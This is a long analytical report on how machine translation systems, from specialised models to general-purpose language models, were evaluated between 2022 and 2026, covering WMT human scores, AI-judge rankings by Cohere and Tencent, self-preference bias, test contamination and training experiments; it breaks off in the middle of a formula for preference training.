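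Every text now came with instructions, for example on formality, glossaries or file formats, and WMT counted ignoring one as a translation error. This brought the test closer to what customers ask for and suited systems that take requests in plain language. The leading systems still failed often. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026*, used an AI judge to check how well their own tuned model, Lumen, followed the instructions. Lumen and GPT-5.5 each passed 83.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 83.7%. Lumen's pass rate varied widely by language, at 100% when translating into Japanese and 60.6% into Russian.

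The organisers called their report on the results "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", according to the conference programme on Machine Translate. "Contrastive" refers to contrastive ESA and "dynamic" to the sampling. Earlier competitions left the weakest systems out of the human evaluation to save money. With dynamic sampling, the organisers choose which translations to have scored as the evaluation proceeds, so they can include nearly every system without scoring every system on every text. For spoken dialogue, the raters watched the original video. The teams had a transcript with errors and could also use the video if their system could process it.

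The organisers released the individual scores in August and September 2026. They comprise about 102,000 annotations of 48 systems, with more than 560,000 marked errors. *In the Blind* analyses them for 16 of the 23 directions. The figures below are taken or derived from its calculations, so they may differ from the official ranking, which could combine the segments differently.

Six systems stood out. The first column of figures gives each system's approximate average human score on about 7,450 segments, calculated from the gaps that *In the Blind* reports between that system and the team's own entry. The second gives the average rank that Kim and colleagues' AI judge gave each system across 21 translation directions before the human scores came out.

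| System | Kind | Human score | AI judge's average place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general-purpose model | 82.7 | 10.5 |
| TRIVE | agent that combines and checks translations | 82.6 | 5.4 |
| Wayfinder | agent that combines several models and checks the result | 82.6 | 4.5 |
| Lumen | translation-tuned model, 14 billion parameters | 82.4 | 4.5 |
| UvA-MT | two general-purpose models with an AI judge | 80.7 | 5.0 |
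| GPT-5.5 | general-purpose model | 80.2 | 4.6 |

The first four systems are effectively tied. Lumen is the most interesting of them for this report's comparison because it is a specialised system, small enough to meet the limit for constrained models, that matched one of the strongest general models of the summer. Its developers had trained it on all four kinds of instruction that WMT had announced, so it was specialised for this competition as well as for translation, while a general model did equally well without any preparation.

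UvA-MT, from the University of Amsterdam, shows that extra processing steps can add little. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a text and then revise the translation seven times. An AI judge compared the resulting 16 versions in 142 pairwise contests and chose the winner. Human evaluators scored the result about two points below the output of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison is not quite fair, since Gemini 3.5 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper and faster line of models, but a user with access to Gemini 3.1 Pro would have done better by using it directly.

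The AI judge was right about most of this group but badly wrong about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it placed behind several systems that people rated lower. It made a similar mistake with the human translations (scores below).

#### Results by language pair

*In the Blind* studies the scores as part of an effort to build reference translations automatically. The team had seven families of models translate every document, used automatic metrics to choose among the results, and submitted the selection, which the organisers entered in the competition as PseudoRef. Some of the chosen translations came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rest came from models that anyone can download, mainly the translation-tuned TranslateGemma and Tencent's HY-MT1.5.

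The table compares the average human score of the six leading systems in each direction, again calculated from the reported gaps, with the score of PseudoRef. The last column shows how much of PseudoRef came from the downloadable models.

| Direction | Segments scored | Six leading systems | PseudoRef | From downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | 691 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 55% |
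| Czech–German | 192 | 84.6 | 78.4 | 53% |
| English–Ukrainian | 691 | 84.6 | 78.9 | 44% |
| English–Thai | 691 | 84.3 | 77.0 | 26% |
| English–Indonesian | 691 | 82.6 | 74.8 | 54% |
| English–Icelandic | 647 | 82.5 | 79.1 | 24% |
| English–Armenian | 691 | 82.2 | 81.0 | 3% |
| English–Russian | 664 | 81.6 | 72.4 | 48% |
| English–Kazakh | 643 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 16% |
| English–Korean | 167 | 81.0 | 69.9 | 27% |
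| English–Estonian | 591 | 80.3 | 77.1 | 24% |
| English–Simplified Chinese | 70 | 77.3 | 66.0 | 66% |
| English–Belarusian | 435 | 76.5 | 67.5 | 17% |
| Chinese–Japanese | 541 | 75.6 | 72.9 | 36% |
| English–Traditional Chinese | 88 | 69.2 | 65.3 | 49% |
| English–German | 173 | 69.0 | 59.7 | 61% |

Scores can be compared only within a row. The higher figure for Armenian than for German does not show that machines translate better into Armenian, because different people scored the two languages, the mix of texts differed, and the German figure rests on 173 segments. Within rows, the pattern is fairly regular. PseudoRef was close to the leaders where it consisted almost entirely of translations by GPT-5.5 and Gemini, as in Armenian, and mostly further behind where the downloadable models supplied about half of its translations. Belarusian is the main exception.

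The team also compared the systems on identical segments. Where PseudoRef used GPT-5.5 or Gemini, it was within about two points of all six leaders and ahead of two of them. Where it used a downloadable model, it averaged 65.2, 14 to 17 points behind all six. On spoken dialogue, the gap was 23 to 26 points.

The gap between the general and translation-tuned models partly reflects what each was given to work with, as well as how well it translates. The general models received WMT's instructions and, in some runs, example translations and a description of the video or screenshot. TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 ran with their developers' standard prompts, which contain only the languages and the text. They therefore could not follow WMT's instructions, and the raters counted this as an error. Lumen, also a tuned model, did receive the instructions and finished among the leaders. Still, anyone who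 uses a downloadable translation model with its standard prompt on this kind of material may have the same problem.

#### Where the human translators finished

The organisers included human translations made from scratch and machine translations that a person had corrected. The translations made from scratch had the highest average of all the systems in the 16 directions. Kim and colleagues' AI judge had placed them thirteenth on average, probably because it penalised their freer wording.

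The corrected translations came eighth, below all six leading systems, if every segment counts equally, and second if every document counts equally. A spoken dialogue is a single segment, while a software text can have more than 30, so spoken dialogue made up about 20% of the segments in the analysis of PseudoRef but 66% of its documents. People had their clearest advantage in spoken dialogue, where the corrected translations averaged 83.4 and PseudoRef 63.9 on the same segments. Outside spoken dialogue, the difference was 2.2 points.

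Material with pictures and sound was harder for strong systems too. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with a video or screenshots. The difference between the best systems and a professional would be much smaller for written reports than for film dialogue.

These positions are approximate. The human entries covered only six of the 16 directions, and the two kinds mostly covered different ones. Because of dynamic sampling, raters also scored the systems on overlapping but different sets of texts. The translators' first place is based on an average over the texts on which they were scored, and their lead may be smaller or absent in any one language.

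### The five years together

| Year | Directions | Scoring by people | General-purpose models | Specialised systems | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21 | direct assessment | none entered | all entrants; commercial engines near the top in several directions | – |
| 2023 | 14 | direct assessment | GPT-4 among the best in several directions | still level or ahead in others | – |
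| 2024 | 11 | ESA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top cluster in 9 directions | Tower 70B first in the automatic ranking | – |
| 2025 | 16, plus 15 scored by software | ESA; MQM for two | Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 | Shy-hunyuan-MT first in the automatic ranking, much lower with people | top cluster in 6 of 15 |
| 2026 | 23 | contrastive ESA | Gemini 3.1 Pro among the leaders; GPT-5.5 about two points behind | Lumen level with Gemini 3.1 Pro | from scratch: first on average |

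General-purpose models went from being absent to leading the rankings by human judges within two competitions, and they have stayed at the top. The table does not show how fast translation has improved, because the texts got harder in 2025 and the scoring protocol changed in 2026. The human translations are not a constant baseline either. They fell behind the machines in most language pairs in 2025 and led in 2026, after the organisers changed the languages, the scoring, the translators' brief and the share of spoken material.

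Only the rankings among systems that translated the same texts can be compared from year to year. The change from 2025 to 2026 is the more informative one for someone choosing a system. In 2025 one general model was ahead of nearly every other system. In 2026 a tuned model with 14 billion parameters, two systems that combine models, and a large general model finished within half a point of each other. The tuned model had caught up with the best general model, at least when its developers prepared it for the task and it could read the same instructions.

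The results from these five years show much less about commercial translation services. These services were strong in 2022, but by 2025 the only one in the English–Japanese comparison was in the lower half of the table. None was among the six leaders in 2026, but the organisers had announced that they would focus on models with downloadable weights and collect fewer proprietary ones. Customers cannot use WMT to find out whether a chatbot is better than DeepL, because the commercial services appear under code names.

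The results also go out of date quickly. Teams had to submit by July 2, 2026, and by November the Tencent team was comparing its models with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol. WMT has not yet evaluated either model with human judges, so claims about them rest on automatic scores and AI judges.

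## Comparisons by automatic scores and AI judges

Two large comparisons from autumn 2026 come from Cohere and Tencent, which both have their own translation models. Because software did the scoring, the tests could include more systems and languages than human raters have time for. However, the results change a great deal with the choice of texts and judge, as the first studies of language models as translators had already shown.

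### The first comparisons, 2022 and 2023

In November 2022, Vilar, Freitag and colleagues at Google published *Prompting PaLM for Translation*, a test of the company's 540-billion-parameter language model. PaLM's training text was 78% English, and its developers had not deliberately included any parallel text. The researchers put five example translations in each prompt and had PaLM translate news from the 2021 WMT competition. Professional translators marked the errors under MQM rules. The table gives the average MQM penalty per segment (lower is better) and the BLEU score (higher is better).

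| Direction | Best WMT 2021 system | Google Translate | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 1.18 / 42.0 | 1.59 / 39.8 | 1.58 / 32.8 |
| German–English | 1.31 / 41.9 | 1.71 / 40.9 | 1.92 / 38.0 |
| English–Chinese | 2.47 / 36.9 | 3.23 / 36.2 | 3.24 / 29.2 |
| Chinese–English | 3.11 / 33.4 | 3.12 / 32.2 | 3.60 / 25.3 |

When translating out of English, PaLM was level with Google Translate in the translators' judgment but seven points behind on BLEU. The best specialised systems were clearly ahead of both in three of the four directions. PaLM wrote fluently but left things out. From German into English, it made 51 major omissions, compared with 19 for the best specialised system.

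For *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?* (2023), Jiao, Wang and colleagues at Tencent tested ChatGPT a few weeks after its release. They could only use it through the web page, so they sampled 50 sentences from each test set and scored the translations with BLEU. From German into English, ChatGPT scored 43.7, close to Google Translate's 45.0, but from English into Romanian it scored 24.9 against Google's 46.0. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, they reran some of the tests. It scored 45.7 from English into German, ahead of Google (41.2) and DeepL (41.5), but was still three points behind Google from Chinese into English. They concluded that ChatGPT had become a good translator, but 50 sentences are too few to settle differences of a few points. ChatGPT's score from German into Chinese also fell from 34.5 to 30.8 between December and the end of January, after an update to the product.

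Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues at Microsoft ran a much larger test in *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023), with 18 translation directions and about 1,000 to 2,000 sentences in each. They relied mainly on COMET-22. From Chinese into English, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 81.6 and the best WMT system 81.0. On the same translations, the WMT system had the higher BLEU score, 33.5 against 25.0 for the OpenAI model. They concluded that GPT models were very competitive in languages with plenty of data and limited in other languages.

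Automatic scores may also mislead in comparisons between two chatbots. *ChatGPT as a Translation Engine* (2025) reports a Japanese–English test in which automatic scores favoured GPT-3.5 over GPT-4, while human raters found GPT-3.5 more accurate and GPT-4 more fluent.

Most of these conclusions are out of date, since newer general-purpose models have led WMT's human rankings or shared the lead since 2024. But the measures still disagree. *OpenWHO* (2025) compares NLLB with the general model DeepSeek-V3 on news in five languages, including Tamil and Zulu. NLLB was ahead on a character-overlap score, 53.6 to 51.4, and the two were level on the learned metric MetricX. On literary texts, DeepSeek-V3 led on both measures.

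Small general models can still lose to small specialised translation models. In *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation*, Arcan (2026) tested three general models that fit on a home computer, all some generations old. When he asked for one language at a time, the best of them for French, a model with 14 billion parameters, had a COMET score of 0.867, while a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.871. The gap was wider for Romanian, at 0.846 against 0.891. When he asked the 14-billion-parameter model for five related languages in a single request, its French score rose to 0.879, ahead of NLLB.

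### Cohere's comparison of September 2026

Kocmi and colleagues compared Cohere's North Small Translate with 12 other language models (two of them also Cohere's) and two commercial services. They included only language models with downloadable weights and fewer than a trillion parameters, which excludes GPT-6, Claude and Gemini. The main test used the WMT 2026 texts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored each translation once for meaning and once for fluency, without a reference translation, and the two scores were averaged.

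They also ran an older test, WMT24++, which consists of English texts from the 2024 competition with human translations into 55 languages and dialects. They scored this test with xCOMET. The table shows eight of the 15 systems.

| System | WMT26 texts, AI judge | WMT24++ texts, xCOMET | Glossary terms in place (%) | Long document | Structured text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 80.6 | 89.7 | 48.9 | 93.7 |
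| Mistral Large 3 | 81.6 | 78.3 | 91.2 | 20.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 81.6 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 19.5 | 59.4 |
| DeepL | 81.4 | 81.8 | 47.8 | 56.5 | 64.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5 | 79.2 | 92.1 | 19.4 | 95.1 |
| Command A+ | 76.5 | 81.0 | 68.7 | 30.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 72.3 | 76.6 | 83.8 | 20.8 | 93.2 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 | 38.1 | 21.3 | 48.8 |

Google Translate came 13th of 15 in the first column, with a score of 68.2, and third in the second, with 80.8. Depending on which score is quoted, language models can appear to have overtaken Google Translate or not. Both the texts and the measure changed between the two columns, so the table cannot show how much each contributed to the difference.

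The WMT26 texts are harder to translate than the 2024 texts. Kocmi and colleagues had people mark errors in one strong system's output on both sets, in nine languages. The share of segments with at least one major error was 15.8% on the 2024 texts and 24.0% on the 2026 texts. In Mexican Spanish it rose from 14.2% to 34.9%, but in Korean it fell from 29.9% to 19.3%. The two rounds took place in different months with partly different raters, which may explain some of the unevenness. Kocmi and colleagues call the older test nearly solved for major languages, though a major error in one segment out of six is still a lot for anyone who has to publish the translation. But if most translations have no serious error, a metric has few errors to detect, and its bias towards particular wordings has more influence on the ranking.

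The gap between two systems can widen on harder texts even when the judge stays the same. In Tencent's *Hy-MT3*, Microsoft Translator, a commercial service, was 6.1 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol in translation to and from English on FLORES, a public set of sentences with professional translations into about 200 languages. On the WMT26 texts it was 23.0 points behind. Under a judge from OpenAI, the gaps were 4.3 and 14.8 points. The two tests cover different languages, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the wider gap.

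The measure also matters. On 24,000 segments that people had scored for Cohere, the AI-judge method agreed with the human scores on 51.0% of comparisons between two translations, and xCOMET agreed on 44.9%. Cohere therefore had good reason to trust the judge more than xCOMET, although the judge disagreed with the human scores on nearly half of the pairs. Cohere also trained its own model partly on rewards from an AI judge, so the model's training had prepared it for this kind of test.

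The averages also hide large differences between languages. Gemma 4 31B, a free general model, beat DeepL in German (89.6 to 86.4), French (90.4 to 86.6) and Japanese (90.9 to 84.6). DeepL beat Gemma in Estonian (81.0 to 53.1) and Icelandic (67.2 to 41.3). DeepL was far ahead across Europe as a whole, but a customer who needs only German and French might reasonably prefer Gemma.

#### Glossaries, long documents and structured text

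The results in the last three columns of the table depend heavily on how Cohere set up the tests. For glossaries, the testers counted a term as correct if the prescribed form appeared in the translation. A Russian term with the right case ending would count as a miss if that ending differed from the glossary's. The measure also does not check whether the term fits the sentence.

In the long-document test, the testers joined two English texts and sent them as a single request for translation into each of nine languages. They cut the result into 85 segments and scored each against a reference with xCOMET. Most of the general models scored about 20. Such low scores probably mean that much of the text was missing or misaligned with the reference, since these models translate single paragraphs well. DeepL scored far higher, but Kocmi and colleagues could not tell whether its service splits long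 texts before translating them. A user could split the text by hand for any of the other models.

The structured-text test used web pages and data files whose code had to stay intact in translation. Gemma did slightly better than Cohere's model, even though Cohere took the material from the same kinds of data it had used for training, which should have been an advantage. Some tasks required translating only certain fields. General models often handle such requests, which may be one reason Google Translate and DeepL scored much lower.

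### Tencent's ranking of November 2026

Tencent's comparison includes the large closed models that Cohere left out. The Hunyuan Team's main score is the average from two judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.5, both Chinese general models. Their second measure uses GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, with the GEMBA prompt. The team gave all three judges reference translations.

| System | Kind | DeepSeek and Qwen as judges | OpenAI model as judge |
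|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, thinking | general | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, thinking | general | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, thinking | general | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | general | 91.84 | 83.25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, thinking | general | 91.45 | 82.56 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, thinking | general | 89.92 | 82.23 |
| Hy-MT3-30B | tuned | 88.50 | 81.87 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, not thinking | general | 88.02 | 81.08 |
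| Index-Translate-35B | tuned | 78.75 | 79.24 |
| iFlytek Translator | commercial service | 73.26 | 69.21 |
| Microsoft Translator | commercial service | 71.09 | 69.91 |
| Tower+ 72B | tuned | 53.98 | 53.10 |

Each figure is the average of four tests: FLORES in 33 languages, FLORES in 64 languages with less data, the WMT26 texts, and translation between Mandarin and five other languages used in China, such as Tibetan and Uyghur. Among systems that answer without a reasoning step, Tencent's Hy-MT3 leads Qwen3.8-Max by 88.50 to 88.02 only because of the Mandarin test. Without it, both average 90.05, and Qwen would lead by almost a point with the OpenAI judge. Including the test makes sense for a Chinese company, but it matters little to someone translating between Spanish and Polish.

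The low averages for commercial services also partly reflect the choice of languages. A service that returns nothing for a language scores 0, the same as if it had returned nonsense. Microsoft scored 89.1 between English and the 33 main languages, 18 points above its overall average. But on Tencent's set of difficult Chinese–English texts it scored 71.1, against 93.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 88.9 for Hy-MT3. Coverage cannot explain that gap, because Microsoft supports both languages.

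#### When the judge is also a contestant

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first in a ranking where it gave half of the scores itself. The OpenAI judge ranked it fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 first. This looks like self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own output, but the evidence is mixed.

The DeepSeek and Qwen judges use a different scale from the OpenAI judge, so the useful comparison is how much higher the pair scored each system than the OpenAI judge did. The DeepSeek model in thinking mode scored 11.4 points higher with the pair. The other five thinking models in the table scored 7.7 to 9.4 points higher, so DeepSeek's gap was at least two points larger than theirs. The main score averages the DeepSeek and Qwen judges, so if Qwen was neutral, the DeepSeek judge must have added about four points to account for the difference.

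If the DeepSeek judge favoured everything the model wrote, its translations without thinking should also have benefited. They got only 5.3 points more from the first pair, compared with 6.9 for Qwen3.8-Max without thinking. Another explanation is that a model checks for the same things whether it is revising its own draft or judging someone else's translation. It would then remove the faults it penalises as a judge, and an error it missed when revising, such as a misread idiom, it would miss again when judging. The OpenAI judge had a similar conflict of interest, since GPT-6.1 Sol was in the table and came second. Under that judge, the top six systems are within about one point of each other, so their order means little.

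Researchers have suggested how self-preference could arise. According to Gao and colleagues, models see a great deal of their own text in the later stages of training, particularly reinforcement learning, and may come to favour phrasing that they find probable. Estimates of its size vary widely:

- *MITRA-Swarm* (2026) reports on a translation system that uses one judge internally and a separate one for the published results. The internal judge gave scores 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points higher in all 12 test conditions. This could be self-preference, but a judge that is simply more lenient would produce the same pattern.
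- *M-GATE* (2026) used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges of sentences that had been through another language and back into English. When each judge's score for its own model was compared with the average of the other two judges, the excess was only 0.035, and most of the effect came from the Google judge.
- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models judge selections from a shared list of story constraints. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. It returned when the researchers attached labels, even false ones.

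The study by Chae and colleagues did not involve translation, where style is always present. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which did cover translation, found that the style of a response and the judge's later training affect the bias. Hiding the systems' names is therefore necessary but probably not enough. Evaluators could simply leave out a judge's scores for models from its own maker, or use judges from companies with no system in the test.

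Judges can also report totals that don't match the errors they list. In *MITRA-Swarm*, the total that a judge reported differed from the sum of its listed errors in 96.4% of cases, by 16.4 points on average, so the researchers calculated the totals themselves.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its texts or their translations were in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a translation it has seen, so its score may overstate how well it translates new texts. The risk is greatest for public tests that have been online for years.

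Vilar and colleagues measured this for PaLM by searching its training data for runs of 15 word pieces from the reference translations. They found such overlaps for 30.8% of the French–English test from 2014 and 19.7% of the German–English test from 2016, but for only 0.3% to 2.1% of the four tests from 2021. PaLM's developers had reported that it could rival specialised systems on older tests, but it fell behind them on the 2021 tests. PaLM matched Google Translate on the learned metric only in French–English, the direction with the most overlap. This suggests that overlap raised PaLM's score, but Google's system may also have seen these older texts, and French–English is an easy language pair.

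A test sentence can overlap with training data without having leaked. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) scores each test sentence by how much of its source or translation appears in a training text. Its examples include a photo credit and a sentence directing readers to a privacy policy, the kind of text any large collection of web pages would contain. A high match for a long, unusual sentence is much stronger evidence of a leak.

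In a test like FLORES, contamination can spread between languages because the same sentences appear in all of them. A model that has memorised the Portuguese version of a sentence about a volcano may recognise the names and topic in the Finnish version and produce the memorised Portuguese, even if its Finnish is poor. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) found that memorised text in the target language can raise scores from many source languages. FLORES makes up half of Tencent's average and has been public for years, so models in the ranking may have memorised some of it, though the scores cannot show whether any did.

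New texts are the best protection against testing a model on texts it saw in training. Cohere finished its model before the WMT26 texts came out. Tencent published its results in November, when the texts had been available for several months.

Puchol, Gómez González and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems on Images with Text*, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with M2M100, a classic translation model, on pictures containing sentences from 2014 and 2017 tests. From German into English, Gemini got a BLEU score of 41.4 and M2M100 got 19.1. Because the tests are old, Gemini may have seen the sentences in training. It also read the pictures directly, while M2M100 had to work from text that a separate program had extracted, with errors in 11% of the German words. The comparison is useful to someone choosing a way to translate pictures, but it is weak evidence of how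 the two models would translate the same clean text.

### Imperfect references

Most overlap metrics and many learned ones treat the reference as a correct translation. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, checked this assumption against the MQM scores that WMT collected from 2022 to 2024. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, none ranked first in any of the three pairs. Depending on the pair, annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments.

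They then planted errors in good references and measured how the scores of existing translations changed. The errors included typing mistakes, untranslated words, added sentences, missing negations, swapped names and references in the wrong language. For five of the seven error types, the ranking of nine translation systems hardly changed, with at most two of 36 pairs switching places. Rankings over a whole test are therefore fairly robust to many kinds of reference error. The learned metrics did worse when the reference was in the wrong language. In 12% of cases, xCOMET scored a translation higher with such a reference than with the correct one.

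Kim and colleagues consider swapped names the most serious problem. When the references contained them, up to eight of the 36 pairs changed places under chrF. The result is hard to accept as it stands, because chrF scores rose by 43 points on average when the names were wrong. Changing "Ulm" to "Bonn" in the reference for a station notice should lower a correct translation's chrF score, because the two texts then share fewer characters. The changed names alone therefore cannot explain the rise. GPT-5.5 made the swaps and may have reworded the rest of the sentence, bringing it closer to machine translations. This would also explain why the rise was smaller when more names were changed.

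One test in *REBEAL* scored 288 error-free English-to-German translations using a second human translation as the reference. Some of these references contained errors that the translators had made. The average xCOMET score was 0.961 with error-free references and 0.910 with flawed ones. CometKiwi, which doesn't use references, showed an even larger drop on the same segments, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments with flawed references were probably harder or less usual, so the drop in xCOMET scores can't be attributed to the references.

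Leaving out references avoids these problems, and with a strong AI judge it may barely reduce agreement with human scores. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge in five languages, with and without references. The correlation with human scores changed by less than 0.07, in no consistent direction.

An AI judge without reference translations relies on its own standard of good translation, which can put human translators at a disadvantage. The FACET judge, also by Kim, Park and Kim, ranked the human translations made from scratch at WMT 2026 about 13th on average, although human raters scored them highest. They ranked from eighth in Icelandic to 20th in Ligurian, while corrected machine translations came first or second wherever they were entered. In Ladin, the judge ranked GPT-OSS 120B first, although its average rank across all languages was 18.4. The judge,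 GPT-4.1 mini, and GPT-OSS are both OpenAI models. GPT-OSS may be unusually good at Ladin, but it is at least as likely that the judge handles Ladin poorly and scored familiar-looking text higher.

### What survives the discounts

Some findings remain even if we exclude the scores that Cohere and Tencent gave their own models and any result that depends on a single judge or on reference translations.

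The order of Cohere's table is fairly well supported. Six of its systems also appear, in the same order, in the ranking that Kim and colleagues produced with FACET: Cohere's translation model, Gemma 4 31B, Command A+, Mistral Medium 3.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Kim and colleagues have no stake in Cohere's products, but both judges are OpenAI models that worked without reference translations, so they may favour the same kinds of translation.

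Some commercial services still trail the leading general models by a large margin. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21 points higher than Microsoft Translator with one set of Tencent's judges and 13 points higher with the other. Human scores at WMT in 2025 also put a commercial engine, ONLINE-B, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Not every service is far behind, since DeepL was close to the best open models in Cohere's test. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction, because all the judges were general-purpose language models and may prefer the way such models write.

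The leading general models (DeepSeek, Claude, GPT, Kimi, Qwen and Gemini) can't be ranked reliably, because they are too close together and their order depends on the judge. Tencent's claim to have the best non-thinking system isn't reliable either, because it depends on the Mandarin test.

Neither test compares DeepL with the strongest closed models, which is the comparison many users would most like to see. Only Gemma 4 31B was in both tests. In Cohere's test, DeepL was 1.9 points ahead of Gemma on the WMT26 texts. In Tencent's, GPT-6.1 Sol was 5.4 points ahead of Gemma with the main judges and 1.6 points ahead with the OpenAI judge. Using Gemma as a common reference would put GPT-6.1 Sol somewhat ahead of DeepL or level with it, depending on the judge. This estimate is very rough because the tests covered different languages and Gemma's quality varies greatly from one language to another.

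## Experiments on scale and translation-specific training

Rankings show which system is ahead but rarely why, because systems from different companies differ in size, training data, tuning and computation per answer. Experiments that change one of these at a time give a better explanation. Researchers mostly run them on models small enough to train several times, so the results are least certain for the largest models.

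### Where general models learn to translate

Google's PaLM could translate well, particularly into English, although its developers had not deliberately given it any parallel text. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched its training data for parallel text included by accident. One program tagged each word's language and picked out passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. Another compared the meanings of sentences within each of these passages and kept close matches as translation pairs. Only 0.34% of all passages contained such a pair, but in a dataset of 780 billion word pieces this came to more than 30 million pairs.

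To find out whether the pairs mattered, they trained small versions of PaLM with and without the passages that contained them, about 0.5% of the training examples. They then tested translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with five examples in the prompt. Removing the passages lowered the BLEU score from 14.8 to 8.9 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 30.4 to 27.4 for one with 8 billion. Both models trained on the same amount of text, which was probably too little for the larger one, so it is uncertain exactly how fast the effect shrinks as models grow.

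In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of this experiment. They trained 12 models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English plus German, Spanish or French. With the full web corpus, the models averaged 22.3 BLEU. Removing every document that contained more than one language, about 2% of the corpus, lowered the average to 9.8. Putting back only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. Documents that mixed languages without translating were five times as common, but putting back only those raised the average to just 12.4.

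The useful documents included thesis abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries and Airbnb listings. Models trained without them kept the gist of a sentence but lost details. One left the word "immediately" out of a German sentence about students who should receive a grant.

A general-purpose model therefore does train on translation, if only incidentally. A specialised model differs in how much parallel text it gets and in who chose that text. Languages do not benefit equally. Briakou and colleagues found that the number of passages with translations in a language was strongly correlated with the amount of ordinary text in that language (0.94). Timing also matters. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that got all its parallel text at the start of training learned to translate from English into Chinese, then lost the ability completely once the parallel text ran out.

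A model may also be able to translate without showing it. When Briakou and colleagues labelled the French part of PaLM's prompt "Français:" instead of "French:", and did the same for other languages, translations out of English improved by 14 chrF points on average. Most of the gain came from PaLM answering in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%. The gain disappeared when the prompt included five example translations. *Translation Heads* (2026) reports a similar result for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 before any instruction training. After researchers adjusted about 1% of its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one, the model translated at least as well without an instruction to translate as with one. A low score for an untuned model can therefore result from an unsuitable prompt.

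### Two views of what scale does

One conclusion from these experiments is that size alone will make specialised training unnecessary. A larger model usually trains on more text, which contains more accidental translations. It also stores more of the knowledge that translation requires, such as what a term means in insurance law. Removing the translation passages from the training data lowered the smaller PaLM model's score by 40% and the larger one's by only 10%, which fits this view.

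The opposing view is that specialised training remains useful at every model size. Most of the general training text for even the largest model is unrelated to translation, and the translations it includes from the web are of mixed quality. Developers who tune a model can choose difficult texts, discard bad translations and reward good ones. They can also start from the best general model they have, so the tuned version should never be worse at translation than its base.

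Hardly anyone disputes that bigger models translate better or that tuning helps small ones, but there is disagreement about whether the gain from tuning disappears as models grow. A clean test would compare the same model before and after tuning, at several sizes, using a measure that played no part in the tuning. Several published experiments make this comparison at several sizes, but few use an independent measure.

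### The steps of translation training

Developers of tuned models combine up to four kinds of training, usually in the order below. ALMA and Tower, two model families published in 2024, helped establish this order. Tower's successor, Tower+, added general instructions and reinforcement learning to balance translation against the model's other abilities, according to *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (Shang, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

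Continued pretraining resumes the original task of predicting text, but on texts the developers choose. Shang and colleagues, at Xiaomi, did this with Gemma 3 models of 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, using up to 3 billion word pieces for each of 46 languages. They used parallel text first and made up the rest with ordinary text. More text helped at every size, but with diminishing returns, especially in the larger models. Parallel text seems to matter most here as well. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that replacing the Southeast Asian half of its parallel text with unrelated text in the same languages lowered the average translation score from 31.1 to 22.0 out of English and from 38.0 to 23.2 into English.

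In supervised tuning, the model trains on requests to translate, each paired with a good translation. This takes little data. Shang and colleagues tried between 1,000 and 100,000 sentence pairs. With the largest models, about 100,000 were enough for good results in all 46 languages. Zong, Bei and colleagues (2025), in *DLUT and GTCOM's Large Language Model Based Translation System for WMT25*, compared training a model to translate directly with training it to correct a classic model's draft. For a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, direct translation gave better results in all five language pairs they tested.

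Many of the good translations used for tuning come from larger general models. Shang and colleagues took theirs from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, keeping the version that scored best on automatic metrics. For TranslateGemma, Google's team had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 128 translations of each text and kept the one that scored best on MetricX. They used human translations for languages with less data. A small tuned model that does well against general models may get some of its quality from a general model, so its results are weak evidence against scale.

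Preference training uses pairs of translations of the same text, one better than the other. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual method, the developers make this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

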